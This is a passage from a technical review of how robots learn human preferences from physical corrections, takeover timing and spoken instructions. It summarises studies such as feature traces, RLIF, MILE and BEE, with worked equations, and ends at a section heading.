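Now suppose the robot judges each push only by how much it improves the score. The first push improves the score by 0.1 for someone who cares about the bag and by 0.5 for someone who doesn't, so the robot takes it as evidence that the person doesn't care. The second push improves the score by 0.9 for someone who cares and by 0.5 for someone who doesn't. This evidence exactly cancels the first, leaving the robot undecided.

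Finding the best series of pushes is slow because the computer has to choose when to push and how hard. Li and colleagues do this for each candidate set of weights before the task starts and store the results. This is practical for a few candidates but would take a lot of computation if the weights could take many values.

Fifteen people tried the method remotely, using arrow keys in a web browser to correct simulated robots that were heading for the wrong place. Learning from the final path was about as accurate as learning from the sequence of corrections when there was one robot, but much less accurate when there were two that had to keep a set distance apart.

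Nine more people came in to push two real arms carrying a grocery bag, with five attempts each. The robot had to identify the right objective from three candidates:

| How the robot interpreted the pushes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Together, as a sequence | 82% |
| From the final path only | 53% |
| Separately | 31% |

A robot that treated the pushes separately learned nothing useful, since guessing would be right a third of the time. The gap is large, but the researchers chose a task in which no single push could satisfy the person, so the result shows how badly separate interpretation can fail but not how often it does in ordinary use. They also told participants which objective to convey, so participants weren't expressing their own preferences.

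### When the robot lacks the right feature

Suppose someone sitting at a table pushes a robot arm sideways because it is too close to their body. The robot has a feature for closeness to the table but none for distance from people. If the push also happens to lower the arm, the robot will learn to stay near the table. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce misspecification, in which no setting of the weights on the robot's features matches what the person wants.

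More pushes won't solve the problem, because each update changes the weights in proportion to the change in the robot's features, and none of those features measures distance from the person. Keeping a probability for every possible set of weights doesn't help either. The robot can still work out which set fits best without noticing that they all fit badly, just as the arm could when its list included a notepad and a roll of tape but not the drawer.

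Bobu and colleagues use the effort a person puts into a correction to detect when the robot's interpretation fits poorly. Pressing straight down lowers the robot's arm with the least effort, so someone who pushes it mostly sideways probably wanted something else.

The noisily rational model already includes a number for how reliable a person is, $\beta$. Researchers usually fix it in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each push and treat it as a measure of how well the robot's features explain what the person did. They call it situational confidence in a longer account of the method, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, which gives the estimate as

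$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_h\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u_h$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of independent directions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on effort.

With $k=2$, for down and sideways, and $\lambda=1$, a push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared size of $9+1=10$. Pressing straight down by 3 units would have lowered the arm just as much, with a squared size of 9. The difference is 1, so $\hat\beta=1$. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has a squared size of 25, so the difference is 16 and $\hat\beta$ falls to about 0.06. This push also lowers the arm by the same amount, but the robot should be much less confident that it was about height.

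To find out which values of $\hat\beta$ count as low, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a moving arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of its cup. They then calculated the confidence $\hat\beta$ for each push, with and without the relevant feature on the robot's list. Confidence was significantly higher with the feature (p = 0.0017). When the feature was missing, the pushes still noticeably changed other features, and a robot using the ordinary rule would have learned from those changes.

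From these recordings, the robot can estimate the probability $p$ that a new push concerns something on its list. The update rule then becomes

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

If $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary rule, and if $p$ is 0, the weights don't change. When a push changes table closeness by 0.3 and $p$ is 0.1, the weight rises by only 0.03. The robot must solve the equation numerically, since $p$ depends partly on the new weights. Because people often change several features by accident, the researchers estimate confidence separately for each feature.

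The robot should learn little from a push when its confidence is low, because a $\beta$ of 0 means treating the push as a disturbance, which carries no information about what the person wants. The robot now treats only the pushes it can't explain this way. It could also respond to low confidence by stopping to ask what the person meant, which Bobu and colleagues suggest for tasks that people and robots do together.

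Twelve people tested the method on an arm that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot had no feature for the fault they were correcting, and there the robot that estimated its confidence came closer to the desired behaviour than one using the ordinary rule (p = 0.001). When the robot did have the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but didn't rate it better at understanding them or at completing the task. That makes sense, because a robot that correctly ignores a push it has no feature for still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

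### False confidence and false doubt

A robot can be confident and wrong if a feature it has happens to change along with the one it lacks. Bobu and colleagues showed this in 2020 using full demonstrations, which the same method can handle. Twelve people guided the robot's arm while keeping a cup away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from the person. From one starting position, its confidence was correctly low. From another, some people's paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were trying to avoid it.

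The robot also made the opposite mistake. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature for this added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the ideal path dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Compared with that path, people's gradual movement looked like a poor attempt, and the robot often couldn't tell from a single demonstration what the person wanted. Combining all 12 demonstrations gave the right answer. An engineer can therefore include the right feature but define it differently from how people understand it.

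People may also push inefficiently because they find it hard to push well. Someone with a tremor, or who can reach the arm only from the side, may care about nothing but height and still push at an awkward angle. The robot would then learn little from their pushes. The participants in these studies were mostly young and technically trained, so the results don't show how common this problem would be among people who use assistive arms.

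A longer list of features is more likely to include what the person cares about, but it also contains more features that a push can change by accident. Bobu and colleagues add that a robot with a richer set of possible objectives can nearly always find one that fits a single push. It may need many different pushes before it can tell that no objective fits them all.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

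The confidence estimate limits the damage but doesn't give the person what they wanted. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot ask for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. The person then teaches it the missing feature using "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the gripper directly above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the gap. They repeat this from different heights and in different directions.

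A trace doesn't have to be a good way of doing the task. The robot assumes only that the feature gets weaker from start to finish, so every earlier point should have a higher value than every later one. A trace with 39 points, the average in the experiments with the real arm, therefore provides 741 comparisons. A neural network learns a value $\phi(s)$ between 0 and 1 for each state $s$ by fitting these comparisons to a version of the noisily rational model:

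$$P(s\text{ ranks above }s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

This allows for some wobble in the person's hand. The network also learns to give all starting points similar values and all end points similar values, so that traces in different directions share a scale. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0, then uses the earlier push it couldn't explain to set the weight.

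An expert who knew the method taught six features to a real robot arm. With ten traces for each, most of the learned features closely matched the intended ones across 10,000 positions the arm could reach. The least accurate was a complex feature that penalised hitting two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. Training on the arm's position and orientation together was difficult because the network learned accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained on one or the other.

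In three tasks, Bobu and colleagues compared the method with a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the correct ones (p < 0.0001), although the demonstrations contained more data points. One likely reason is that a robot learning from demonstrations has to work out what matters and how to balance it against everything else at the same time. Traces also cover places a good demonstration would avoid, such as the space directly above the laptop.

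Non-experts also taught features fairly well. In a study run in a simulator because of the pandemic, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a virtual arm with a cursor. The features they taught were far more accurate than untrained ones and not significantly less accurate than an expert's (p = 0.096), though with so few people the study could easily have missed a difference. Several participants complained about the cursor, and one thought moving a real arm by hand would have been much easier.

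The researchers told these participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly. A trace could help someone who can't describe what is wrong, because it doesn't require a word for the feature. But the person needs to know where the feature is strong and where it is weak, and be able to move the robot from one to the other. Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to do this for something as abstract as comfort. A massage client who feels only that something is wrong wouldn't know where to start the trace.

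*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends traces to robots that learn before they start work. The person teaches each feature separately and then gives demonstrations that show how to combine them.

### Learning without a list of features

Mehta and Losey compared their neural network, which needs no list of features, with feature traces and with coactive learning, which relies on a fixed list. Ten simulated people each gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the robot had every relevant feature, the network did as well as the other methods or worse. When one feature was missing, it matched coactive learning on one task and beat it on the other two, and it beat feature traces on all three. When the robot had no features, the network did best on every task.

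Mehta and Losey also had 15 people teach a real robot arm that started with no information about the task. Each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, and the whole process took about ten minutes. The arm's final path was closer to the intended one than the paths from two rival methods on all three tasks, and closer than the path from a third method on one task. This is good evidence that a robot can learn a simple preference without a ready-made list, but it doesn't show that corrections alone are enough.

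These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that it is better to learn features first, but the two papers measured different things. Bobu and colleagues checked the learned reward all over the arm's reach, including places far from the training data, while Mehta and Losey scored the robot's final path. A network could learn enough to produce a good path and still be wrong about the reward elsewhere. Each paper also found its own method better, so an independent comparison using both measures would be useful.

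### Correcting the scene instead of the robot

Traces fail if two features change together every time the arm moves. Suppose the gripper is 5 centimetres from both a laptop and the cup beside it. If the person drags the arm 30 centimetres away, it moves away from both objects, and further traces will usually do the same, so the robot can't tell which object the person wanted it to avoid.

More recently, Ngui and colleagues adapted feature traces for their virtual scene, where people move the objects rather than the robot's arm. If a person drags the laptop 30 centimetres away, only the laptop's position changes, so neither the cup nor the arm's speed, posture or path can explain the edit. People can also change an object's properties, such as by replacing a full cup with an empty one.

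The method can't convey preferences about speed or posture because the robot's motion stays fixed. Ngui and colleagues therefore recommend using scene edits alongside corrections to the arm.

The original feature-trace network was compared with two other designs. The relational model receives each object's type, properties, and position relative to the gripper. The graph model, which has two versions, represents the scene as a network of linked objects and learns which relationships matter.

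| What the model had to learn | Original network | Relational model | Graph models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop, from arm movements | Learned it | Learned it | Learned it, though one version needed more data |
| Avoid the laptop, from scene edits | Learned only small areas above the laptop | Learned it | Avoided too wide an area |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it, from scene edits | Failed to link the preference to the laptop | Came close to the correct answer | Avoided too wide an area |
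| Avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup, from arm movements | Treated open and closed cups alike | Less accurate than the graph models with a closed cup | Made almost no error with a closed cup |

Scene edits helped the relational model but not the original network. The original network received the same edits, but its inputs contained too little information about the scene to connect the preference with the laptop. For the relational model, moving an object one way is equivalent to moving the gripper the other way, so it can learn from either.

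In the open-cup test, the researchers moved the arm away from the laptop while it carried an open cup, then gave an equal number of examples with a closed cup, in which no position was better than another. They didn't use scene edits. These examples make the preference clear to a person watching. But the original network's input doesn't include whether a cup is open, so the network can't distinguish the two sets of examples, and more of them wouldn't help.

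A correction can teach a robot only about differences it can represent. This applies to neural networks as well as to short lists of features, because a network can't learn from information it doesn't receive. In Ngui and colleagues' system, engineers still enter the properties of each object by hand, such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. If someone moves a cup out of the robot's way because it belonged to their grandmother, the robot may learn to avoid cups, or fragile things, but it can't learn the actual reason.

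## What the moment of stepping in reveals

Most of the methods described so far learn from how a person physically corrects the robot and ignore the time before they touch it. But someone watching the coffee arm could grab it at any point in the trip. If they leave it alone for six seconds and then grab it as the mug nears a laptop, both the wait and the moment they chose are evidence about what they want.

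*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a jar on the edge of a countertop. People are likely to step in if the jar is glass and less likely to if it is plastic, even though the robot moves the same way. The decision to step in therefore depends on how bad the person thinks the result would be, and the shape of the correction may not show this.

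### When stepping in is worth the trouble

In their model, a person steps in when the behaviour they want beats what they expect from the robot by more than the cost of acting:

$$P(\text{steps in})=\Phi\left(\frac{V_{\text{own}}-V_{\text{robot}}-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

$V_{\text{own}}$ is the value, by the person's own standard, of the action they would take, and $V_{\text{robot}}$ is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot. The penalty for stepping in is $c$, and $\sigma$ sets how much chance affects the decision. The function $\Phi$ gives the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below the value in brackets. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 1, the probability that the person steps in is about 31, 50 or 84 per cent when $V_{\text{own}}$ exceeds $V_{\text{robot}}$ by 0, 0.5 or 1.5 respectively.

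The model uses an expectation because the person has to decide before the robot acts. Two people with the same preferences may therefore step in at different moments if only one has seen the arm spill coffee.

Under the formula, not stepping in is also evidence of what a person prefers. Suppose someone who doesn't mind the mug passing near a laptop sees no gap in value, while someone who does mind sees a gap of 1.5. At any given moment, the first person has a 69 per cent chance of leaving the arm alone, and the second has a 16 per cent chance. Not stepping in therefore raises the odds that a person doesn't mind by a factor of 4.4, while stepping in raises the odds that they do by a factor of 2.7.

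These figures depend heavily on how much effort it takes to step in. If the person would have to get up and cross the room, the effort value might be 2. Someone who minds would then step in 31 per cent of the time, and someone who doesn't mind about 2 per cent. Stepping in is now strong evidence that the person minds, because it multiplies the odds by 13.6, but staying in the chair divides them by only 1.4. A robot can't interpret a person's inaction without some idea of how hard it would have been for them to act. Korkmaz and Bıyık set the effort value by hand for each task, and in their simulations they adjusted it so that the simulated person intervened less than 30 per cent of the time.

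### Four readings of one takeover

Suppose the arm carries the mug well for seven steps, then drifts towards the laptop in steps 8 to 10. At step 11 the person takes hold of the arm, and by step 15 they have steered it clear.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues treat such an episode as a set of limits on acceptable behaviour in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), and give a fuller account in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). They assume that the person leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is good enough and takes over as soon as it isn't. The robot learns a cost for each action in each situation. The costs must be below a fixed limit in steps 1 to 7 and above it in steps 8 to 10. In steps 11 to 15, the person's actions must have lower costs than the alternatives. The researchers choose how many steps before the takeover count as bad.

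The robot mainly learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions, because the limits don't rank one acceptable action above another. This takes little data. In real and simulated driving, the system learned from scratch to avoid collisions with about a minute of expert control.

This is also a cautious way to interpret inaction. Someone who wants the mug at 10 centimetres may let it pass at 14 because reaching out isn't worth the trouble. The robot then learns that 14 is acceptable, which is true, without concluding that 14 is ideal. Other methods infer more from inaction. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) starts by observing that people tend to take over when a robot struggles to enter a bottleneck in the task, and hand back control once it is through. As Korkmaz and Bıyık describe the method, the robot learns to copy the person's actions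 during takeovers and its own actions the rest of the time, with different weights. This training would encourage the robot to keep carrying the mug at 14 centimetres.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses only the onset of the takeover as feedback. The action at step 10, just before the person takes over, earns a reward of −1, and every other action earns 0. Reinforcement learning then lowers the value of earlier actions that led to the takeover. If the robot discounts future rewards by 10% per step, an action at step 7 that was bound to lead to the takeover has a value of −0.73. The robot learns to avoid situations in which people take over, and the person's own movements don't have to be good for this to work.

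Luo and colleagues focus on the moment of stepping in because, they argue, people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right to step in, but a car that copied the driver would learn to slam on the brakes instead of avoiding the situation. Luo and colleagues tested their method, RLIF, with simulated supervisors that could judge the robot's actions better than they could act themselves. In one task, a robot hand had to turn a pen, and the weakest supervisor scored about 10 on a scale where the reference expert scores 100. The robot trained with RLIF scored 64, compared with 29 for HG-DAgger, an older method that copies what the supervisor does during takeovers. RLIF scored only 28 when the supervisor stepped in at random moments, so its advantage depended on the timing.

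The RLIF paper proves a limit on how far the learned behaviour can fall short of the best possible. The limit depends on the better of the supervisor's judgement and skill, and on how large a mistake the supervisor lets pass. With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes and then succeeded every time. However, the robot receives the same reward whether the person is satisfied or hasn't noticed a problem.

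MILE uses all fifteen steps. The robot trains two neural networks together, one to predict what the person would do and one to predict what the person expects the robot to do. It adjusts both until the threshold model gives a low probability of intervention at steps 1 to 10 and a high one at steps 11 to 15. It also trains the first network to give a high probability to the person's actual steering. The method needs no reward function, because under the noisily rational model the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. If the person would be ten times as likely to steer round the laptop as to carry straight on, the difference in value is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. After training, the robot uses only the first network, as its policy.

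Korkmaz and Bıyık tried this on a real robot arm that had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The arm's initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time. In a separate study with ten people, the threshold model predicted interventions better than a neural network without this structure. It also did better than always predicting that nobody would step in, which would have been right 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

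Wang and Fitzgerald turn the episode into comparisons. They rank the corrected motion above the motion it replaced, and they tried two ways of ranking the moments before the takeover against one another. One assumes that the person sees the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse, so step 1 ranks above step 2, step 2 above step 3, and so on until the person steps in. The other assumes that the person sees it improve up to a peak and then decline, and the learner has to estimate when the peak came. The second seems to describe the mug better, since it was making good progress until step 8.

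### What 120 people's corrections contained

The data come from an experiment reported in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each participant supervised a seven-joint robot arm as it tried 64 times to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push it at any time. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the robot followed preset paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or missed the holes, and everyone received the full payment. The first report covered 60 people, and the later data set covers 120.

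Wang and Fitzgerald's 876 corrections come from the later data set. For each kind of comparison, they tested how well a network could infer the person's goal and how well its scores could be used to forecast the number of seconds until the person stepped in. Lower figures are better in both columns, which come from the runs that the researchers used to choose their settings:

| What the network learned from | Divergence from the true goals | Average forecasting error |
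|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned motion, compared moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Corrected and planned motion, compared as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| A steady decline before the correction | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| A rise and then a decline before the correction | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

People's actions after stepping in best predicted their goal, provided that the network compared the motions moment by moment. The robot's behaviour beforehand best predicted when they would step in. Assuming a steady decline worked better on both tests than assuming a peak, although the peak looked more realistic.

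The researchers then combined the two best sources, keeping a separate score for each. The combination did well on both tests, and they conclude that when and how people correct a robot provide complementary information. But the combination wasn't significantly better than the steady-decline comparisons alone on either test, so the behaviour before a correction may contain much of the same information about the goal as the correction itself.

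The order of events also mattered. Shuffling the scores leading up to a correction worsened the forecasts of five of the six methods compared, including the combination. The combination worked about as well on people whose corrections it hadn't seen during training. A version of MILE adapted for the comparison was significantly worse than the combination on both tests, and it inferred goals less accurately for new people.

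The forecasts cover only trials in which the person stepped in, so they predict when a correction will come but not whether one will. The researchers also gave the forecasting network the true goal, which a robot in need of correction often wouldn't have. Because every goal was a place to put a shape, the study can't show whether timing reveals preferences about how a task is done.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used the same data to test when during a correction its timing is useful. When a correction starts, the robot knows only where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they began to move it. Adding the time of the grab improved the robot's inference of the goal, except when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the motion. Once the person had let go, timing added nothing, because people usually let go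 very close to the hole. Timing could therefore help a robot respond sooner, but it matters little if the robot can wait until the push ends.

In a study of what prompts people to step in, a model that used seven features of the robot's motion predicted corrections better than one that used only the efficiency of its path. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions, which suggests that people pay more attention to whether the robot is moving as they expect than to how far it still has to go.

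### Learning from takeovers without inferring a goal

Many current robots learn from takeovers without inferring any goal from them. Engineers supply the goal as a reward for finishing the task, and the takeovers help the robot earn that reward sooner. The robot may copy the person's actions or treat a takeover as a reward or penalty.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, start from a vision-language-action model, a large learned controller that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. They leave this model unchanged and train a small network to adjust the movements it proposes. Another network learns from takeovers how a person would correct a proposed movement and how much such corrections vary in each dimension. Consistent corrections become tight requirements, and varied ones leave the robot more freedom. The training keeps this quantity below a limit:

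$$\rho=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the robot's movement in dimension $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the movement the network predicts a person would make, $\sigma_i$ is the spread of the corrections and $D$ is the number of dimensions. Suppose people's corrections to a robot plugging in a phone charger vary by 1 millimetre sideways and 10 millimetres in height. A movement 2 millimetres off sideways adds 4 to the sum, but one 2 millimetres off in height adds only 0.04. Within the limit, the robot can look for movements that work better than the person's.

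On three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE succeeded 91 per cent of the time on average, compared with 58 per cent for the next best method given the same amount of data. People also intervened less on the real tasks. When the robot was learning to plug in a charger, for example, the intervention rate was 12 per cent with BEE and 23 per cent with the other method.

BEE could preserve a preference about how a task is done that the reward leaves out. If people consistently pressed the mug down, the constraint would keep the arm near the lower height. The robot would have learned a range of acceptable movements for situations like those in its data, but not what makes them acceptable.

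Variation doesn't always mean indifference, though. Wang and colleagues found in a 2025 experiment that people who put more physical effort into a correction made it more precisely, so someone who corrects the mug's height loosely may be saving effort. Consistency can be equally misleading, because a person who always pulls the mug towards themselves while lowering it will teach BEE a tight requirement they never intended.

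*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a bonus for the actions a person takes during a takeover, which encourages it to try similar ones. In the mug episode, RLIF would penalise step 10, while Q-OIL would reward steps 11 to 15. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the bonus would also spread back to the steps that led to the takeover, and the robot would learn to value drifting towards the laptop. Q-OIL prevents this by judging what follows each action with a second estimate of long-run reward that leaves out the bonus.

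In tests on a two-armed robot with a pretrained vision-language-action model, the method got a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 per cent of attempts, compared with none for the best rival method. The robot poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70 per cent of attempts, compared with 30 per cent for the rival. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less and the robot learns mostly from the task reward. If someone had been taking over only to lower the mug, that reward would not reinforce keeping it low.

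*UniIntervene++*, by Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), automates most of the supervisor's job. A learned scheduler decides when to interrupt the robot's policy and when to hand back control. During an interruption, the system either guides the arm back to a demonstrated path or runs a programmed routine. It also periodically lets the policy run alone to measure its improvement. Over five tasks, the human intervention rate was 0.77 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for HIL-SERL, in which a person must watch and take over. Average success rose from 84 to 90 per cent.

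Using a scheduler to interrupt the robot when that would improve its performance on the task reward saves a great deal of human work but removes most of the evidence about what the person prefers. People then take over only for safety, so their inaction no longer suggests that they like how the robot is doing the task.

### When the timing misleads

People take time to notice a problem and reach the controls, so the action just before a takeover may be harmless while the real mistake came a second earlier. Spencer and colleagues' method can allow for this delay by marking a whole stretch before the takeover as bad. It can also mark the first moments of the person's control as bad, since the robot may still be in a poor position.

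People sometimes delay a correction deliberately. Only 876 of the 3,585 corrections in the Yale data set met Wang and Fitzgerald's requirement of beginning in the first 90 per cent of the robot's planned motion. Most people apparently waited until the robot had almost finished. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may watch how a failure develops before they take control, but their threshold model can't represent this because it uses only the current situation.

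Teegavarapu and colleagues studied the problem by having eight people supervise simulated robots on three tasks. The value of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not the person stepped in. What differed was the progress it had made over the preceding steps, so they propose that people intervene when

$$V(s_t)-V(s_{t-k})<\delta$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the value of the present situation, $V(s_{t-k})$ is its value $k$ steps ago and $\delta$ is the least progress the person will accept. On data not used to fit it, this rule caught 61 per cent of the moments when people intervened. A rule based on how bad the current action was caught 45 per cent. But only 18 per cent of the progress rule's predicted interventions were correct, compared with 11 per cent for the other rule, so neither is a reliable guide to individual decisions. The participants were also supposed to step in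 when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may have built in part of the result.

The same study supports the idea that people judge better than they act, at least with an awkward controller. By the researchers' measure, 30 per cent of takeovers moved the robot further from completing the task. But when four people supervised robots learning with different methods, RLIF failed to learn in the time available. A penalty at the start of a takeover may carry too little information when the robot has only a few thousand steps to learn.

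Inattention makes non-intervention especially easy to misread. In the earlier example, one moment without an intervention raised the odds that the person didn't mind by a factor of 4.4. If the robot treats every tenth of a second as a separate decision, one second of inaction raises those odds by a factor of more than two million. But someone who is looking at their phone at the start of that second is probably still looking at it at the end. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they looked away for the whole second, the odds can't rise by more than a factor of 3.3, however many moments the robot counts.

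Trust also affects whether people correct a robot. Wang and colleagues tested one robot that would have succeeded in 75 per cent of trials if left alone and another that would have succeeded in 25 per cent. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the poor robot (p < 0.0001) and were more prone to make unnecessary corrections to the good one (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected people to trust the good robot too much and miss its mistakes, and to correct the poor one even when it was about to succeed. Perhaps people who watch a robot fail repeatedly lower their standards or give up on correcting it, while those who watch a good robot notice small deviations.

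Whatever the reason, these decisions would mislead a robot that learns from them. When someone interrupts a motion towards the right hole, RLIF penalises a good action and Spencer and colleagues' method marks it as unacceptable. When someone lets the poorly performing robot carry on towards the wrong hole, Spencer and colleagues' method marks that motion as good enough. The threshold model includes the person's expectations, but Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that these are accurate, and people who interrupt a successful motion have often predicted it wrongly. The model also uses a fixed cost of stepping in, so it cannot represent a person whose standards change as they watch the robot succeed or fail.

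## Telling compared with showing

Someone who wants the coffee arm to carry the mug lower can press the arm down or say "lower". Either way, the robot can rule out some of the preferences the person might have. We can therefore compare speech with touch by looking at which preferences the robot can rule out from each.

### Each signal as a choice among signals

Jeon and colleagues turn the idea that every kind of feedback is a choice into a single formula. If the choice set $\mathcal C$ contains every signal the person could have given, and the grounding $\psi$ links each signal to motions, the probability that someone with reward function $R$ gives signal $c$ is

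$$P(c\mid R,\mathcal C)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[R(\xi)]}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}e^{\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[R(\xi)]}}$$

This is the noisily rational model with one addition. A sentence may describe many motions, so its score is their average reward. Jeon and colleagues call any signal that fits the formula a reward-rational choice. Metz and colleagues later applied the same description to six types of feedback, including one in which a person gives a value to every situation with certain features.

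In the grid world with the rug, "Avoid the rug" refers to all the paths to the goal that stay off the rug, each with equal probability. Jeon and colleagues calculate that the sentence gives the robot about as much information as a correction that shifts one path off the rug. The same scheme covers an off switch, which someone watching the robot can press or leave alone. If they press it, the robot can infer that they would rather it stay where it stopped than finish what it was doing.

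The choice set matters because a robot can learn more from an instruction when it considers what else the person might have said. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so, and a robot that takes this into account will set off and go round the water.

A person rarely lists the alternatives they considered, so the robot has to assume a choice set and may assume the wrong one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such mistakes by comparing the robot's assumed set with the person's actual one. Suppose someone in a chair can reach the top of the robot's arm but not its far side. If the robot assumes they could have pushed in any direction, it will treat their downward press as a decision not to push sideways. Similarly, a massage client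 may say "harder" only because they don't know the robot understands numbers.

### What a push and a sentence rule out

If the person never makes mistakes, the formula reduces to inequalities. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this form to compare types of feedback. In the notation used for the coffee arm, each inequality is

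$$\theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)\big)\ge 0$$

where $\xi^+$ is the motion the person prefers and $\xi^-$ is the alternative. The press on the arm raised the mug's closeness to the table by 0.3 and lowered its tilt by 0.1. It therefore rules out every pair of weights for which $0.3\,\theta_{\text{close}}-0.1\,\theta_{\text{tilt}}$ is negative, which is half of all pairs. The other half still includes someone who doesn't care about height and only wants the cup upright.

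"Carry it lower" also rules out half of the pairs, but a different half. It excludes every pair in which the weight on closeness is zero or negative, including that of the person who only wants the cup upright. "Ignore the tilt" rules out far more, because it leaves only the pairs in which the weight on tilt is exactly zero, and no single push can narrow them that much.

Larian and colleagues compared four types of feedback that don't use words, in a small grid world with two features. With five signals of each type, demonstrations ruled out the most possible weights, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited signals, comparisons ruled out the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. A demonstration ranks one path above every alternative from the same starting point, so it produces many inequalities at once. But demonstrations only rank the best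 path above the others, whereas comparisons can rank any two paths and corrections can rank any two with the same start. Similarly, in earlier simulations by Jeon and colleagues where the robot chose which type of feedback to request, demonstrations were the best choice at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

Larian and colleagues' simulated teacher never makes mistakes, so the order could be different for a tired person pushing a heavy arm. Their other main result, which doesn't depend on the teacher's skill, is a proof that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function uncertain, because the paths available there may not vary in every way that matters. For example, a person can't teach a robot to avoid laptops by pushing its arm in a kitchen that has no laptop. The paper's solution is to teach in several carefully chosen environments, which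 left almost no loss of performance in tests on layouts the learner hadn't seen. A simpler solution for a person who can speak is to mention a laptop that isn't in the room.

### Counting bits on a scale of force

Suppose a massage client's preferred force lies somewhere between 0 and 10 newtons, with every value equally likely. A bit is the amount of information that halves the possibilities, so a signal that picks out one of $N$ equal ranges carries $\log_2 N$ bits:

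| Signal | Ranges it can separate | Information |
|---|---|---|
| One of three equally likely words, such as "gentle", "medium" or "firm" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A noisy push that the robot can resolve to 2 newtons | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| A push that the robot can resolve to 0.5 newtons | 20 | 4.3 bits |
| A spoken number, correct to 0.1 newtons | 100 | 6.6 bits |

The figure for three words is a maximum. If clients say "firm" eight times out of ten and each of the other words once, the average falls to 0.9 bits. It falls further if the robot interprets "firm" differently from the client.

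The number at the bottom of the table carries the most information, so speech can in principle convey a lot, but the client doesn't know the number. The advantage of pushing also depends on how accurate the push is. A seven-point scale that the client has practised with would carry up to 2.8 bits, which is more than the noisy push but less than the precise one.

Words can match the precision of a push if the client repeatedly answers "harder" or "softer", as in the earlier example with sixteen levels of pressure. Five answers can separate 32 levels, compared with twenty for the precise push. But this takes five exchanges instead of one movement, and every answer has to be right. A client who answers correctly 90 per cent of the time will get all five right only 59 per cent of the time.

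Bits measure how far a signal narrows the possibilities, and for other kinds of preference a sentence can carry more bits than a push. Suppose a robot has to learn which of eight kinds of object to keep coffee away from, and three of the eight are electronic. Each kind is either on or off the list of things to avoid, so there are 256 possible rules. A push away from a laptop, if the robot interprets it correctly, puts laptops on the list and leaves 128 rules, which is 1 bit. "Keep away from electronics" puts three kinds on the list and leaves 32 rules, which is 3 bits. If the robot also infers that the person would have mentioned anything else to avoid, only one rule is left and the sentence carries 8 bits.

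### How firmly is "firmly"?

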